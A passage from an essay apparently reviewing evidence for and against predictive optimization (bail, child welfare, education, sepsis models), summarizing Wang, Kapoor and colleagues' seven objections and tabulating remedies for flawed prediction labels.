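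Other comparisons mostly favor algorithms too. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result with similar data and conditions, but algorithms did better in three other datasets. The difference was especially large when people weren't told right away whether each prediction was correct.

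But better predictions don't always produce better outcomes. The bail simulations assume that judges would follow the model, which they might not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives two examples from education. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely dropouts found little or no effect.

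### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. The term covers a model that predicts job performance to decide whom to hire, but not one that imitates human essay graders, because imitating graders doesn't involve predicting a future outcome. The paper argues that we should consider many predictive optimization systems illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

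They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for people with a high predicted risk can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The label differs from the quantity of interest | A tool in Allegheny County predicts foster-care placement or repeated referrals as a proxy for child maltreatment |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas that use one pretrial risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
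| People's futures are hard to predict | The developer of a sepsis model claimed an AUC of at least 0.76, but a later study found 0.63 |
| Technical changes can't fix unequal performance between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| People need a way to challenge decisions, which reduces the savings | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
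| People change their behavior to suit the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their own |

Wang and colleagues examined eight systems and found at least partial evidence of every problem in each. But they chose the systems for their importance, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, often because developers reveal so little.

Wang and colleagues also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of who will have an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as the label. The model favors teenagers from wealthy neighborhoods, some families move to get a license, and those who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. Wang and colleagues argue that most other uses have similar problems, which we have grown used to.

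Much of the disagreement with supporters of these models is about how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. Supporters compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella, where you only need to know whether it will rain because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this.

Bail comes close, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. But a judge could also release a defendant and arrange a reminder, and a risk score doesn't show whom a reminder would help. The bail study is good evidence that the model ranks defendants better than judges do, but it doesn't show that jailing those it ranks riskiest is the best policy.

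Several of the objections also apply to human decision-makers, who predict people's futures badly and can be hard to challenge. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. As an alternative, they mention simple formulas that people can work out by hand and that are often about as accurate as machine learning. Anyone can inspect such a formula, though a bad label would harm it just as much.

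It seems right to put the burden of proof on developers, because they have the data and choose the label. But they should only have to show that their model improves on current practice, not that it avoids all seven problems. If judges are jailing the wrong people now, rejecting a better method also does harm.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the label, and a label can have several of these problems at once. The evidence in the last column should come from people like those the model will be used to assess.

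| Problem | Remedy | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Average several measurements | The average is reliable and agrees with a good criterion |
| Errors that differ between groups | Replace the label, or correct it with a random sample | People from different groups with equal scores have equal needs or performance, on a measure the team didn't train on |
| Several flawed labels and no good one | Use a measurement model | The labels' errors are plausibly unrelated, and the result agrees with an independent measure |
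| No outcomes for people who were turned down or jailed | Collect outcomes for a random sample, or compare lenient and strict decision-makers | The benefit remains under pessimistic assumptions about the missing outcomes |
| Error that nobody can measure | Do a sensitivity analysis | The conclusion holds for every plausible amount of error |
| A label that records something narrower than the claim | Narrow the claim | The decision still makes sense under the narrower claim |
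| A model that may be predicting something else, such as race | Reconsider the label | The model passes Coston's test on new data |
| A label that rewards have distorted | Change the label and keep a second measure that nobody is rewarded for | The new label still agrees with the second measure among the highest scorers |
| An input with no information about the trait | Find another input or stop | The model beats guessing when tested against a sound label |
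| A weak label with no better one available | Use it for limited decisions, with a way to appeal | Outcomes are better than under current practice, preferably in a randomized trial |
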